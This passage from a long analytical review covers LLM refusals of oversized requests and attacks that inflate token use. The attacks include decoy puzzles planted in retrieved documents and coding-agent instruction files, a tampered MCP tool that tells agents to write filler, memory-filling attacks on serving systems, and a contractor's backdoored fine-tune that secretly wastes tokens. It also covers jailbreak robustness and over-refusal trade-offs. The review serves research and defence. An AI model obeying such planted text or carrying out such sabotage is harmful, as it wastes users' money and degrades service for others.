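The cap made it impossible to fulfil many of the requests with an explicit length completely, so every substantial answer to them was partial. The judge was given only the answers, so it had to rely on signs in the text, such as an apology or an offer to continue. Two models could write the same 150 questions and get different labels because one answer began with an apology. The published instructions call the text to be judged a "snippet", so the judge may not have received long answers in full. If it received only the beginning, an opening apology would have had even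 more influence on the label.

Some of the benchmark's data suggest that the judge didn't apply the rule mechanically. In a separate test of answer quality, the same judge model rated 34% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to everyday prompts as only partly answering the question, but it labelled just 4.3% of that model's everyday answers as refusals. For Gemma 2 9B the figures were 33% and 5%. The judge evidently didn't treat every incomplete answer as a refusal. But an everyday answer may be partial because it leaves out a fact, which is different from stopping a list early and saying so. Someone would have to read a sample of the long refusals on explicit lengths and tokenizer stress to find out how many were really partial work.

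If GPT-5's token count included hidden reasoning, a 4,000-token refusal might have been a long stretch of reasoning followed by two sentences. The provider would still have had to compute all of it, but the remedy would be to shorten the model's reasoning rather than change how it writes refusals.

Finer labels can change the findings of a refusal study, as can the way researchers send the prompts. Gupta, in *A Cross-Model Study of Over-Compliance in Large Language Models*, scored 3,200 answers from four models to vague, ambiguous, contradictory or nonsensical prompts. A cascade of refusals by Claude Haiku 4.5 showed up on the ambiguous prompts only because the scoring separated outright refusals from requests for clarification. Gupta ran each prompt in its own session and found that the cascade was an artifact of sending the prompts one after another in the same conversation. BenchOverflow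 avoids that mistake by putting each request in a fresh conversation, but it uses one label for outright refusals, partial answers and polite evasions.

### Little evidence about safety refusals

The benchmark deliberately avoids prohibited content. Apart from the possible copyright cases, the refused requests were oversized ones, so Gemma 2 9B's 78.3% refusal rate doesn't show that the model is good at declining harmful requests. Similarly, the long refusals of trivia lists don't show that a refusal to help with malware would also be long.

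OpenAI has, however, deliberately made some safety refusals longer. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI (2025) explains that models from GPT-5 onwards prefer "safe completions" to flat refusals. The model briefly states why it can't answer in full, then gives as much permissible help as it can. Older models typically replied with one short sentence, and newer ones still do in some cases, for instance when a user openly states an illicit purpose. A safe completion could easily look like a continued refusal to a judge, although OpenAI intends the extra text.

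A model might behave differently again when a request is both harmful and oversized. BenchOverflow can't test this because it has no harmful requests, and Qi and colleagues' experiments on how deep safety training goes used harmful requests without demanding length. An experiment could pair harmful topics with harmless ones and ask for a paragraph and for a thousand items on each. If harmfulness triggers a refusal before the requested length has any effect, the two harmful versions should get equally short refusals. If the requested length still affects the response once the model refuses, the thousand-item version should get a longer refusal, perhaps padded with a thousand permissible items.

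### Did alignment training make the difference?

Feiglin and colleagues suggest that the models differ because their developers trained them towards different goals. After learning to continue text, most chat models go through preference training, in which people or other models rate answers and the model learns to produce answers that score well. If raters prefer brief answers, the model should learn to be brief, and if they reward thoroughness, it should learn to carry out long tasks. On this account, Gemma 2 9B learned to reject exaggerated demands, while GPT-5 was penalized little for long answers.

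This explanation is plausible, but the benchmark doesn't test it. The researchers infer how the models were trained from their behaviour, then use that training to explain the same behaviour. The models also differ in size, age and the length of answer they can manage, and an older or smaller model that declines to write a thousand stanzas may be right that it can't. Refusal rates also vary between models from the same developer. Gemma 2 9B refused 78% of requests for an explicit length and Gemma 3 4B refused 23%, while Qwen3 4B refused 82% and Qwen3 8B refused 54%. Training may have changed between those releases, but then the explanation has to be about particular training runs rather than a company's general attitude to length.

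A simpler possible explanation is that the models learned from examples of different lengths, with no reward or penalty for length involved. Gao and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a single very long example could greatly lengthen a model's answers to similar requests.

Experiments on open models could separate these explanations. One experiment could run the benchmark on the same model before and after preference training, which holds its size and earlier training data fixed. Another could train two copies of a model on preference data that differs only in the treatment of oversized requests, rewarding full attempts in one copy and short refusals in the other. If the researchers' explanation is right, the copies should diverge on BenchOverflow and stay alike on everyday prompts. A third copy could learn from longer examples without any preference training. Where developers have published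 the reward model, the program that scores answers during training, an even easier test would be to have it score a full attempt, a partial answer and a refusal to the same request, and see which scores highest. For GPT-5 and the other commercial models, only the developers could run these tests.

### What OpenAI asked its models to do

Feiglin and colleagues cite the September 2025 Model Spec to support their account of GPT-5. In the October version, OpenAI does tell models to take on laborious tasks "without complaint or hesitation" and generally to comply even when the answer will be long. OpenAI also gives reasons for brevity: redundant text wastes users' time and developers' money, and models should avoid answers that a cap would cut off. All of this guidance has the lowest of the document's five levels of authority, so a developer or user can override it, even implicitly.

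The examples are more specific. In one, a user wants a list of all the weeks between late November 2023 and early May 2024, and OpenAI marks a refusal to write it out as a violation. The list has only 23 lines, so it is weak guidance for a request for 1,200 items. In a more relevant example, a developer has set a cap of 1,024 tokens and the user wants changes throughout a file longer than that. OpenAI wants the model to explain the limit, do the first part and offer to continue. It counts three other responses as violations: refusing because the output is too long, writing an abridged version, and running into the cap halfway through.

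If GPT-5 behaved this way on the benchmark, it would write perhaps 4,500 tokens of trivia questions and then offer more. The judge could well label that a refusal because it only partly fulfils the request, so an answer that does exactly what OpenAI wants could appear in the results as a continued refusal. If the model instead kept writing until it reached the cap, its answer would probably count as compliance, though OpenAI considers this a mistake. The size of the problem therefore depends on whether one uses the benchmark's definition of good behaviour or OpenAI's.

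The Spec is only weak evidence of what training achieved. OpenAI acknowledges in the Spec that its production models don't yet fully reflect it. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models against their developers' published guidelines, gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 an average adherence score of 79%. A model with that score could still often ignore guidance that has the lowest level of authority.

OpenAI has also revised the document since. An August 2026 update removed outdated guidance for models that predate reasoning models and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the revision of 29 October 2026 retired most of the detailed style guidance so that style can adapt to what people prefer. The 2025 passage on length is therefore good evidence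 of OpenAI's aims when the researchers tested GPT-5, but not of its current policy.

### Newer models

Developers have since replaced the models in the benchmark. OpenAI (2026) scheduled GPT-5's removal from ChatGPT for 13 February 2026, weeks after the benchmark appeared. OpenAI said that a May update to GPT-5.5 Instant led to fewer overly long responses. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* that by November, OpenAI described that model as more concise by default in its developer guide and suggested that developers reconsider old instructions to be brief.

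These changes probably make GPT-5's baseline of 1,933 tokens out of date. They may have affected the oversized requests much less, because a model that is concise when nobody mentions length could still write all 1,200 questions when asked. Today's larger caps would also let it finish. Testing this on one model with all nine kinds of request would take 3,600 answers. At $40 per million output tokens, that would cost at most $720 with the original cap of 5,000 tokens per answer, and up to about $18,400 with a cap of 128,000.

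## Experiments on reasoning models: does longer thinking buy safety or waste computation?

Attackers can also deliberately lengthen hidden reasoning, which may have inflated GPT-5's token counts in BenchOverflow. A reasoning model reasons until it produces an end-of-thinking token, then writes an answer that ends with an end-of-sequence token. Cost and delay depend on the length of both the reasoning and the answer, but many commercial services show the user only the answer. An attacker can therefore make the reasoning much longer without lengthening the answer.

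The answer can also stay correct, because much of the extra reasoning is rechecking. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes how DeepSeek-R1 breaks a problem down, reaches an interim solution and then rechecks it several times in much the same way. Each problem had a best length of reasoning, beyond which performance declined, and the model couldn't regulate how long it reasoned.

The difficulty of a problem for people poorly predicts how long a model will reason about it. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) measured an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens for Sudoku puzzles on three models, compared with 8,923 for problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. They suspect that the longest reasoning comes from tasks with many small steps that the model can check, because each failed check sends it back to an earlier step.

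### Ten tokens that prolong the reasoning

Si, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs*, used white-box access to search for ten tokens that would prolong the reasoning when added to a school maths problem. Their search minimised a weighted sum of three losses:

- The priority loss makes a long worked solution more likely, but counts only the 1% of its tokens that depend most on the prompt. Words like "the" are easy to predict anyway.
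- The excessive reasoning loss makes the model likelier to use words that open a new line of thought, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively".
- The delayed termination loss lowers the probability of both end tokens at every position, much as Engorgio does with one.

They tested the attack with 50 problems from GSM8K and 50 from ORCA on two small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. The table gives the results with greedy decoding.

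| Model and problems | Reasoning tokens | Answer tokens | Total tokens | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 574 → 1,914 | 266 → 160 | 839 → 2,074 | 70% → 92% |
| Llama 8B, ORCA | 344 → 1,575 | 259 → 167 | 603 → 1,743 | 82% → 80% |
| Qwen 7B, GSM8K | 169 → 1,531 | 310 → 193 | 479 → 1,724 | 82% → 88% |
| Qwen 7B, ORCA | 379 → 1,459 | 248 → 166 | 626 → 1,624 | 86% → 88% |

The three- to nine-fold increase the paper reports is for reasoning alone. The answers got shorter, so total output grew only 2.5 to 3.6 times. On Llama and GSM8K, the time per answer rose from 22 to 55 seconds and energy use grew 2.7-fold. Ten random tokens left Llama's reasoning on GSM8K slightly shorter than normal, so the search clearly mattered, whereas it is unclear whether ThinkTrap's search did.

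Each of the 50 problems accounts for two percentage points, so small changes could be luck, but Llama's rise on GSM8K from 35 correct answers to 46 is too large to dismiss that way. The model may normally stop too early, in which case the attack helped by making it continue. The ten tokens may also have carried hints, because the search for them targeted a worked solution. The additional output comes to about 5,600 tokens per extra correct answer, or 22 cents at $40 per million tokens. Whether that is an efficiency loss depends on how much a correct answer is worth to whoever pays.

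Si and colleagues then sent their prompts to four larger models. The prompts made on Qwen more than doubled total output on o1-mini and o3-mini, and raised it by 20% to 30% on DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ. The prompts made on Llama lengthened the two OpenAI models' output by less and slightly shortened the output of the other two. The researchers explain these results by saying that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ split text into tokens the way Qwen does. That doesn't explain the results for the OpenAI models, which showed the largest proportional increases even though their tokenizer differs from both Qwen's and Llama's.

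### OverThink: a puzzle in the documents

In OverThink, the attack by Kumar and colleagues, the attacker leaves the user's prompt unchanged and plants a decoy problem in a web page or other document that an application might retrieve. The model then solves the decoy while answering the user's question. The usual decoy is a small planning exercise with many arithmetic steps. A language model proposes variants, and the search keeps those that elicit the most reasoning. The text around the decoy gives the model a pretext to solve it without including it in the answer. Kumar and colleagues made a generic version that fits any document and a tailored version written to fit a particular page.

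The researchers tested the generic decoy on nine models. On o1, it raised reasoning from 160 tokens to 7,440 for questions about short Wikipedia passages, and from 570 to 7,150 for questions about current facts. The published ratios are 46 and 13, but the decoy added similar amounts, about 7,300 tokens to the Wikipedia questions and 6,600 to the others. At $40 per million tokens, it adds nearly 30 cents to a Wikipedia question whose reasoning would otherwise cost less than one cent.

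o1's answers stayed short, and its accuracy didn't fall on either set of questions. Accuracy on other models mostly moved by a few points in either direction. The attack was weakest on multi-step story problems with DeepSeek-R1, where reasoning at most doubled. The strongest tailored version made GPT-5 write 15,500 reasoning tokens, 27.7 times the normal number, but more of its answers then strayed into the decoy, which a user might notice.

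The researchers also planted decoys in files read by coding agents. Poisoned instruction files raised reasoning 4.3-fold on OpenAI's Codex, 2.8-fold on Anthropic's Claude Code and 12.7-fold on the open-source OpenCode, and all the resulting programs passed their tests. (The paper's abstract gives 17-fold as the maximum.) Kumar and colleagues conclude that Claude Code is the most robust of the three, but that looks doubtful when everything the agents wrote is counted. Claude Code's reasoning grew by about 400 tokens, while its output grew from 2,495 to 10,545, about as bad as Codex. The agents were apparently writing extra files to solve the decoy, so counting only reasoning tokens leaves out most of the waste.

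Newer models did no better. Under the generic attack, OpenAI's o3-mini wrote 2,180 reasoning tokens and GPT-5 wrote 3,610, although both normally used about 560 for the same questions. Among Anthropic's models, the count rose from 1,710 for Claude 3.7 to 3,900 for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. Kumar and colleagues read this as growing vulnerability. The similar baselines support that interpretation for OpenAI's models. Anthropic's counts under attack could also have risen because its newer models think longer about everything.

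*CODE* (2026) extends the idea to whole collections of documents that an application searches, and uses contradictions to keep the model deliberating.

### ReasoningBomb: teaching a model to set puzzles

In *ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the attacker is an ordinary user on a flat-rate subscription who wants short, natural-looking prompts that make a model think for a very long time. Liu and colleagues trained a language model to write these prompts. They first fine-tuned it on 100 puzzles that fit a set token budget, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well.

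Scoring each puzzle by running the target on it would be slow, especially as the puzzles improved. On the researchers' server, the time per answer rose from 23 seconds for a weak puzzle to 191 for a strong one. They replaced these runs with a small predictor that uses a model's internal state after it has processed the puzzle to estimate how long the reasoning will be, in about a fifth of a millisecond. Its estimates correlated with true lengths at 0.75 on its training data but only 0.56 on new puzzles, where they explained about a third of the variation. This was sufficient because training the puzzle-writing model requires only a rough ranking of puzzles. A further reward for variety kept that model from repeating the same puzzle.

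With a budget of 256 tokens, the puzzles drew 18,759 tokens on average from ten models, eight of them reasoning models. The comparisons put this in perspective:

| Prompts | Mean tokens written |
|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 1,158 |
| Everyday trick questions (SimpleBench) | 4,268 |
| Problems from a 2024 school mathematics contest | 11,926 |
| Puzzles by the same attacker model before training | 12,201 |
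| Puzzles by an ordinary language model | 13,904 |
| ReasoningBomb | 18,759 |

The six- to seven-fold increase over normal queries is relative to the average of the two easiest sets. Compared with puzzles from an untrained language model, the increase is only 35%. Most of the increase therefore comes from asking for something hard, which any user may do for honest reasons.

ReasoningBomb's puzzles drew 24,701 tokens from Claude 4.5, 21,646 from Gemini 3 and 6,783 from GPT-5. The older AutoDoS drew more from Claude 4.5 (32,285), and OverThink drew more from GPT-5 (11,301). Both use much longer prompts, so they score badly on Liu and colleagues' preferred measure, output length divided by prompt length. That measure suits an attacker who types the prompt, but it hardly matters to one who plants a document for other people's applications to read, because those people pay for the input.

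Kumar and colleagues in turn tested ReasoningBomb in their own setting, where it lengthened o1's reasoning by little more than a tenth and lowered accuracy. A puzzle that works when a user asks for the solution presumably has little effect when it appears in a document without an instruction to solve it. Neither result provides much evidence about which attack is stronger in general.

Liu and colleagues also simulated a service on which a tenth of the requests were hostile. These took up 64.3% of the computing time and roughly halved the throughput for everyone else. The share depends heavily on what honest users ask. If hostile requests are k times as long as honest ones, their share of the computation is

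0.1k ÷ (0.1k + 0.9).

A hostile share of 64.3% requires k to be about 16.2, which matches the ratio of 18,759 to 1,158. The simulation seems to assume that honest users ask only short factual questions. If they asked the everyday trick questions instead, k would be 4.4 and the hostile share would be 33%.

### OpenAI's case for thinking longer

OpenAI's researchers have evidence that making models think less, the obvious response for a provider, would make them somewhat less safe. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) attacked o1-preview and o1-mini at different levels of reasoning effort, without training either model to resist the attacks. In some tests, the model had to do a sum and ignore a marked passage in which the attacker tried to make it answer 42 or multiply the result by seven. In others, the attacker hid instructions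 in a web page or asked for things that OpenAI's content rules forbid.

Where the right behaviour was unambiguous, more reasoning usually drove the attack success rate towards zero. A published example of o1's reasoning suggests why. It includes 42 as a possible answer, then identifies the instruction to give that answer as part of the passage the model was told to ignore. The multiply-by-seven attack also failed when the model did very little reasoning, apparently because that was too little to carry out the attacker's instruction.

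Forty human testers then tried to make o1-preview break its content rules at five levels of reasoning effort, without knowing which level they faced. They needed 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, around 16 at each of the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest, so protection didn't rise smoothly with effort. Prompts that had succeeded at one level worked 36% of the time when reused at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

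The main exception was requests that debatably broke the rules. An automated attacker that rephrased such requests succeeded within a few tries, however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the test, not the model, because many rephrased requests no longer broke any rule, and their examples support this. Still, the explanation is convenient because it excludes the failures from the tasks the thesis covers, and debatable requests are a large part of what a public chatbot handles.

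They also noticed that in some runs the model reasoned far more than the task required and seemed stuck in unproductive loops, which they call "nerd sniping". At every effort level except the lowest, the attack succeeded more often in the longest 5% of runs than in runs of median length.

This finding doesn't necessarily contradict their main result. Raising the effort level lengthens the reasoning on the same set of prompts, whereas picking out the longest runs selects unusual ones. A confusing attack could cause both the long reasoning and the failure, so the finding doesn't show that stopping those runs early would have made them safer. It does show that the length of a run isn't evidence of careful reasoning.

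### The reply from open models

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the experiment on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set reasoning budgets of 100 to 16,000 tokens. They cut the model off if it reached the budget and prompted it to continue if it was about to stop sooner.

Despite the title, many of their results agree with OpenAI's. With the larger budget, QwQ-32B ignored about 75% of planted instructions, up from about 35%, and resisted about 80% of attempts to extract a secret from its instructions, up from about 60%. Refusal rates for harmful requests hardly changed on any model, and Qwen3 8B's stayed at around 70%.

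These figures can be used to estimate roughly what the added safety costs. At $40 per million tokens, going from 100 reasoning tokens to 16,000 adds about 64 cents to a request. If that prevents 40 successful injections per hundred attempts, each one prevented costs $1.60. (QwQ itself would be much cheaper to run.) The actual cost per prevented attack is higher, because the service also pays for the extra reasoning on every legitimate request. For harmful requests, the extra reasoning brings no measurable improvement in safety.

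The disagreement with OpenAI is about reasoning that other people can see or that has effects of its own. When Wu and colleagues counted a failure wherever the reasoning contained the forbidden material, longer reasoning made every kind of attack more successful. One 14-billion-parameter model's resistance to planted instructions fell from about 90% to under 20%. Part of this is arithmetic, as with repeated attempts at an attack, because the score counts any lapse and longer text has more chances to contain one. If each token has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. A lapse does real damage if the reasoning leaks a secret, but it matters much less if the model considers a planted instruction, rejects it and answers properly, a distinction Wu and colleagues also make.

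Their test of tool use is more worrying. They let models call simulated tools while reasoning, and one model's resistance to unsafe calls fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning budget grew from 100 to 8,000 tokens. Hiding the reasoning wouldn't help, because a tool call takes effect even if nobody reads the reasoning behind it.

In *Output Length Effect on DeepSeek-R1's Safety in Forced Thinking*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) capped DeepSeek-R1's output at 256, 512 or about 8,000 tokens. Short outputs generally got lower safety scores. With longer outputs, scores rose for some kinds of attack and fell for others, including attacks that used ciphers or several languages. This is weak evidence about the effect of longer thinking, because a 256-token cap may cut the model off before it has answered, in which case the judge is scoring an unfinished response rather than the result of shorter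 thinking. The researchers' own company also made the judge.

Comparing a model with and without reasoning is a cleaner test. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* reports that R1 is less safe than DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning. Small models were also less safe with reasoning. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), Qwen3 8B had a safety rate of 75.6% without reasoning and 52.0% with it. For Pangu, a 7B model, the rates were 99.8% and 75.0%.

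*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) may explain why these results differ from OpenAI's. It found that extra computation adds the most robustness to models that are already robust, for instance because their training included attacks. Given time to think, OpenAI's models may have had more learned rules to apply than the small open models did.

### What the extra tokens are spent on

In both OpenAI's example and the OverThink attack, planted text prompts long reasoning. The model in OpenAI's example uses the tokens to work out whose instruction counts, while the OverThink attack makes the model use them on an unnecessary planning exercise. Whether long reasoning is worthwhile depends on what the model uses it for, which can't be determined from a token count.

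In *RAPO*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this by giving a small model, Qwen3 1.7B, harmful requests at three levels of disguise and labelling each sentence of its reasoning as related to safety or not. The last column of the table is an estimate that combines their figures and assumes the model's reasoning was equally long whether or not it refused.

| Disguise | Mean reasoning tokens | Safety share when it refused | Safety share when it complied | Attack success | Safety tokens (estimate) |
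|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 371 | 55.1% | 27.2% | 9% | 195 |
| Indirect | 712 | 41.9% | 18.7% | 36% | 239 |
| Complex | 1,096 | 24.8% | 6.4% | 58% | 155 |

Reasoning on the complex requests was three times as long as on the plain ones, and the attacks succeeded six times as often. Using total length as a measure of care would have ranked the three groups in reverse order. Reasoning about safety hardly grew, so the extra length came from working on the disguise or the task.

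Wei and colleagues conclude that models need to reason more about safety as requests get more complicated. But the safety reasoning may be a result of the decision to refuse rather than its cause, since a model that is about to refuse will naturally write about harm.

### Has the model decided before it starts?

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) found that a reasoning model's internal state at the first reasoning token can predict whether the model will eventually refuse. They studied four open models with up to about 20 billion parameters, using thousands of harmful and harmless prompts. For each model, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to make this prediction. Given the internal states from one response that ended in refusal and one that didn't, the probe picked out the refusal 84% to 95% of the time. The first word itself predicted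 little, so the information was in the model's internal state.

They then cut the reasoning off at various points and had the model continue eight times from each. After a fifth of the reasoning, the continuations nearly always agreed on whether to refuse. They measured disagreement as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of continuations that refuse. This measure equals 1 for an even split and averaged below 0.2 at the one-fifth mark. A value of 0.2 corresponds to about one continuation in nineteen differing from the rest.

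Between 15% and 34% of the reasoning texts changed direction at least once, from leaning towards refusal to leaning towards compliance or the reverse. To test whether these changes affected the final answer, the researchers sampled 100 answers from just before each change and 100 from just after. Between 71% and 92% of the changes made no significant difference. At least in these models, then, most of the text that looked like deliberation wasn't, and labelling sentences as Wei and colleagues did can't distinguish real deliberation from text that only resembles it.

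Switching reasoning on changed the majority decision for at most 30% of prompts. Three of the four models became more willing to comply with both harmless and harmful requests, while the fourth, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, became more cautious about both. Ri and colleagues also tested models trained with RAPO. On Qwen3 8B, RAPO cut compliance with harmful prompts from 86.9% to 34.7% but raised refusals of harmless ones from 6% to 35%. On GPT-OSS-20B, both rates rose. Wei and colleagues had reported that RAPO cut attack success from 68.7% to 5.6% on a different model and test. More reasoning about safety evidently makes some models refuse more, without making them much better at telling which requests to refuse.

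If these results hold more widely, reasoning models waste a good deal of computation when they refuse. Suppose a model writes 1,096 reasoning tokens, the average for Wei and colleagues' complex requests, followed by a 50-token refusal. At $40 per million tokens, the response costs 4.6 cents, compared with 0.2 cents for the refusal alone. If a fifth of the reasoning is enough to settle the outcome, the rest adds 3.5 cents without changing it.

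These findings may not hold where the harm is hard to see, because a probe can read the decision at the first token only if the prompt already reveals the harm. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on harmful aims that became apparent only after the model combined scattered pieces of a document. Greater reasoning effort produced more refusals, though it took more computation and some failures remained. The first-token result also comes from models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, which nobody outside the companies can probe.

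An experiment on an open model could connect the two literatures. Researchers could take a set of harmful and harmless requests, add an irrelevant decoy to half of them, and run each at several reasoning budgets. They would record whether the model refused, how many tokens it used and what each passage of reasoning was about. They would then cut the reasoning off just before and just after each passage, as Ri and colleagues did, to see whether the passage changed the outcome. The results would show how many tokens went to checks that worked, and whether a decoy only adds tokens or also displaces checking. Zaremba and colleagues saw hints of displacement when their automated attacker sometimes succeeded by distracting the model with unrelated work and the reasoning became abnormally long. If this is common, the same prompt can count as a successful attack under both definitions, excessive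 length and harmful content.

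## Tests on serving systems and agents, and reports from deployed services

How a server shares its processors and memory determines whether a long answer hurts anyone besides the person paying for it. A processor is most efficient when it works on many requests together, so serving software groups them into a batch and writes one token for each request at every step. Older software kept a batch together until its longest answer ended. If 15 answers needed 200 tokens and the sixteenth needed 6,000, new requests waited for all 6,000 steps.

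Modern programs, such as the open-source vLLM, use continuous batching. As soon as one answer ends, a waiting request takes its slot. A runaway answer then holds one slot out of, say, 16, while short requests come and go in the other 15. Wang and colleagues calculate that one hostile request then delays another user's first token, on average, by at most

(time to read the hostile prompt) ÷ (number of slots).

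With 16 slots and a prompt that takes 100 milliseconds to read, that is about 6 milliseconds. The formula doesn't include the length of the hostile answer.

The formula assumes that slots and memory are available, but enough long answers use up both. At 35 milliseconds per token, the normal speed in one of the team's tests, an answer of 8,000 tokens takes 280 seconds. An attacker who sent three or four such requests a minute would keep all 16 slots occupied.

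Memory can run out too, because each entry in the key-value cache takes up

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number.

For Qwen3 8B, this comes to 2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 147,456 bytes. The 48-gigabyte cards in these tests also have to hold the model, which leaves room for roughly 170,000 tokens. That is enough for about 20 answers of 8,000 tokens or 1,300 answers of 128 tokens. A single answer of 128,000 tokens would take up three-quarters of the space.

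When the memory is full, vLLM stops admitting requests. By default it admits them in order of arrival, so a large request at the front of the queue delays smaller ones that would have fit. If the running answers need more room, vLLM evicts the newest one, discards its cache and recomputes the cache later. The computation this takes can grow with the square of the answer's length, and other users wait while the processor does it.

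### Do long outputs delay other users?

In their first experiment, Wang and colleagues ran Qwen3 8B on one card and used LoopLLM's prompts for up to three-quarters of the requests. Other users waited barely longer for their first token, and each later token took about 5 milliseconds (7%) longer because the processor has to read the whole cache at every step. The researchers conclude that attacks on output length mostly slow down the attacker.

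They then built an attack on the shared memory, called Fill and Squeeze. The attacker's program estimates how full the memory is from how fast its own tokens arrive, then varies the length of its requests to keep the memory close to overflowing. The table gives other users' average wait for a first token, in seconds. ExtendAttack, one of the comparison attacks, makes a model do pointless decoding work before it can answer.

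| Model | No attack | Engorgio | LoopLLM | ExtendAttack | Fill and Squeeze (plain requests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 1.80 | 0.85 | 11.05 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.13 | 0.13 | 3.46 | 10.55 | 97.83 |
| Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers | 0.08 | 0.10 | 1.07 | 13.29 | 5.31 |

Fill and Squeeze made users wait 75 times as long on Qwen and 742 times as long on Gemma, using less than a dollar's worth of tokens per run. On Qwen, 1% of users waited 400 seconds or more.

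The same results are evidence against the claim that long outputs alone do little. LoopLLM made Qwen's users wait 12 times as long as normal. ExtendAttack made the Llama model's users wait 166 times as long, a longer delay than Fill and Squeeze caused with plain requests. Neither attack tracks the server's memory, but both evidently caused enough long answers to fill it, because vLLM evicted hundreds of requests. Engorgio caused no evictions and no delay. The first experiment's finding that long outputs do little therefore applies to a server with spare memory.

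Long outputs are also necessary for the attack. When the attacker sent Qwen 3,462 requests, all of them short, other users waited no longer than usual. Long requests sent regardless of the state of the memory raised the average wait to 3.6 seconds, and the full method raised it to 12.1 seconds in the same tests.

Another serving program, SGLang, seems more vulnerable to attacks that only lengthen outputs. It reserves room for up to 4,096 future tokens per admitted request, so it reaches its limit sooner. On Gemma, other users waited 267 seconds under LoopLLM, 212 under Fill and Squeeze, and 201 even under Engorgio. This comparison has no attack-free run, but waits of more than three minutes are clearly abnormal. On Qwen, Engorgio again had no visible effect.

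Spreading the model over eight cards added enough capacity to neutralise an attack of the same strength. In a replay of recorded traffic, the attack cost about 40% less at peak times because honest users had already filled part of the memory.

With an industry partner, Wang and colleagues passively observed a production deployment of a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model and tried to infer its memory use from the timing of tokens. Their estimates fell in the right band 77% of the time with one copy of the model running and 68% with two, compared with 87% in the laboratory. A real service therefore leaks the information needed for the attack, but they did not attack the service, and nobody has shown that the attack would work there.

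The same account explains why earlier tests on small servers had such bad results, since a few long answers can fill a small server's memory. In ThinkTrap's server test, requests began to fail when memory ran out. In Engorgio's, other users' requests were delayed in the queue rather than during computation. Large providers have far more memory, but they also serve larger models with higher caps on output length, so a single answer can take up more memory.

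### An agent that keeps calling the same tool

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, built an attack on agents, whose output cap resets after every tool call. The attacker controls a tool that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside software. The tool's messages describe the job as a series of stages and tell the model to write a long piece of filler at each one. The tool returns the real result only after the last stage. The attacker changes only text that the model reads, and a search program refines the wording.

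If each answer is capped at M tokens, an agent that makes n calls can generate up to n × M tokens in total. In the experiments, M was 16,384 and the agent made about six calls, so the total could reach about 98,304 tokens. Each answer stayed within the cap, but the average totals ranged from 57,255 to 90,298 tokens per question, which is several times the cap and 58% to 92% of the possible total.

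The headline 658-fold increase comes from Mistral Large on one of two sets of questions, where the average output rose from 87 tokens to 57,255. At $40 per million output tokens, the cost of an average answer rises from a third of a cent to $2.29. Seed-32B had the smallest increase, 66-fold, because it normally wrote 1,298 tokens. Its output still reached 85,037 tokens, one of the highest totals, so the ratio alone understates the attack's effect on it.

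These figures exclude input tokens. At every call, the model rereads everything it wrote in earlier calls. For Llama 3.3 70B, which averaged 81,830 output tokens, six equal calls and a final answer would mean rereading about 286,000 tokens. At $8 per million, with no discount for cached input, that would add $2.29 to an output bill of $3.27. Zhou and colleagues treat input as a secondary effect, which may be true of computation, since reading takes little of it, but the added charge isn't negligible.

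The agents usually still finished their tasks. On 96.2% of one set of questions, the attack drew Llama into the long procedure and Llama still answered correctly, compared with a normal success rate of 98.1%. Across the six models, this combined rate ranged from 76% to 96%. It excludes any correct answers that an agent gave without following the long procedure, so the overall rate of correct answers may be higher.

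The search contributed more to reliability than to length. A hand-written version of the tampered tool already led to between 33,000 and 71,000 tokens per question, so an attacker could do much of the damage without the search. On Qwen3 32B, the search raised the average from 37,425 to 65,273 tokens and the combined success rate from 51% to 81%.

The attack also slowed other users' work. The researchers ran a fixed harmless workload beside the attack on a server with eight high-end processors. The workload's speed fell by about half on average, and on Seed-32B it fell from 4,001 tokens per second to 1,417. Peak cache use rose from under 1% to between 35% and 74%, so the slowdown happened even though the cache never filled. Part of the slowdown may reflect a busier machine, because the normal agents finished quickly and left the processors idle. An equal amount of legitimate work would presumably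 have slowed other users as well.

Limits on a whole session capped the cost, but the attack usually reached the limit. All of these tests used an emulator with canned tool results and questions that needed only one tool. A real attacker would also have to get people to connect their agents to the tampered tool. *Clawdrain* (2026) applies the idea to OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines.

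### The same text in twice as many tokens

Each of these attacks leaves a trace, either a long answer or a long series of tool calls. *FragToken* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a way to use more tokens without writing more text. A tokenizer normally turns a common word into a single token, but its vocabulary also contains shorter pieces that spell the same word. A model can write the word either way, and the reader sees no difference. Each token needs its own pass through the model, so writing words in pieces takes more computation.

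The attacker in this scenario is a contractor whom a company hires to fine-tune a model. The contractor trains it on normal answers cut into smaller tokens, then hands it over. The researchers score the result with

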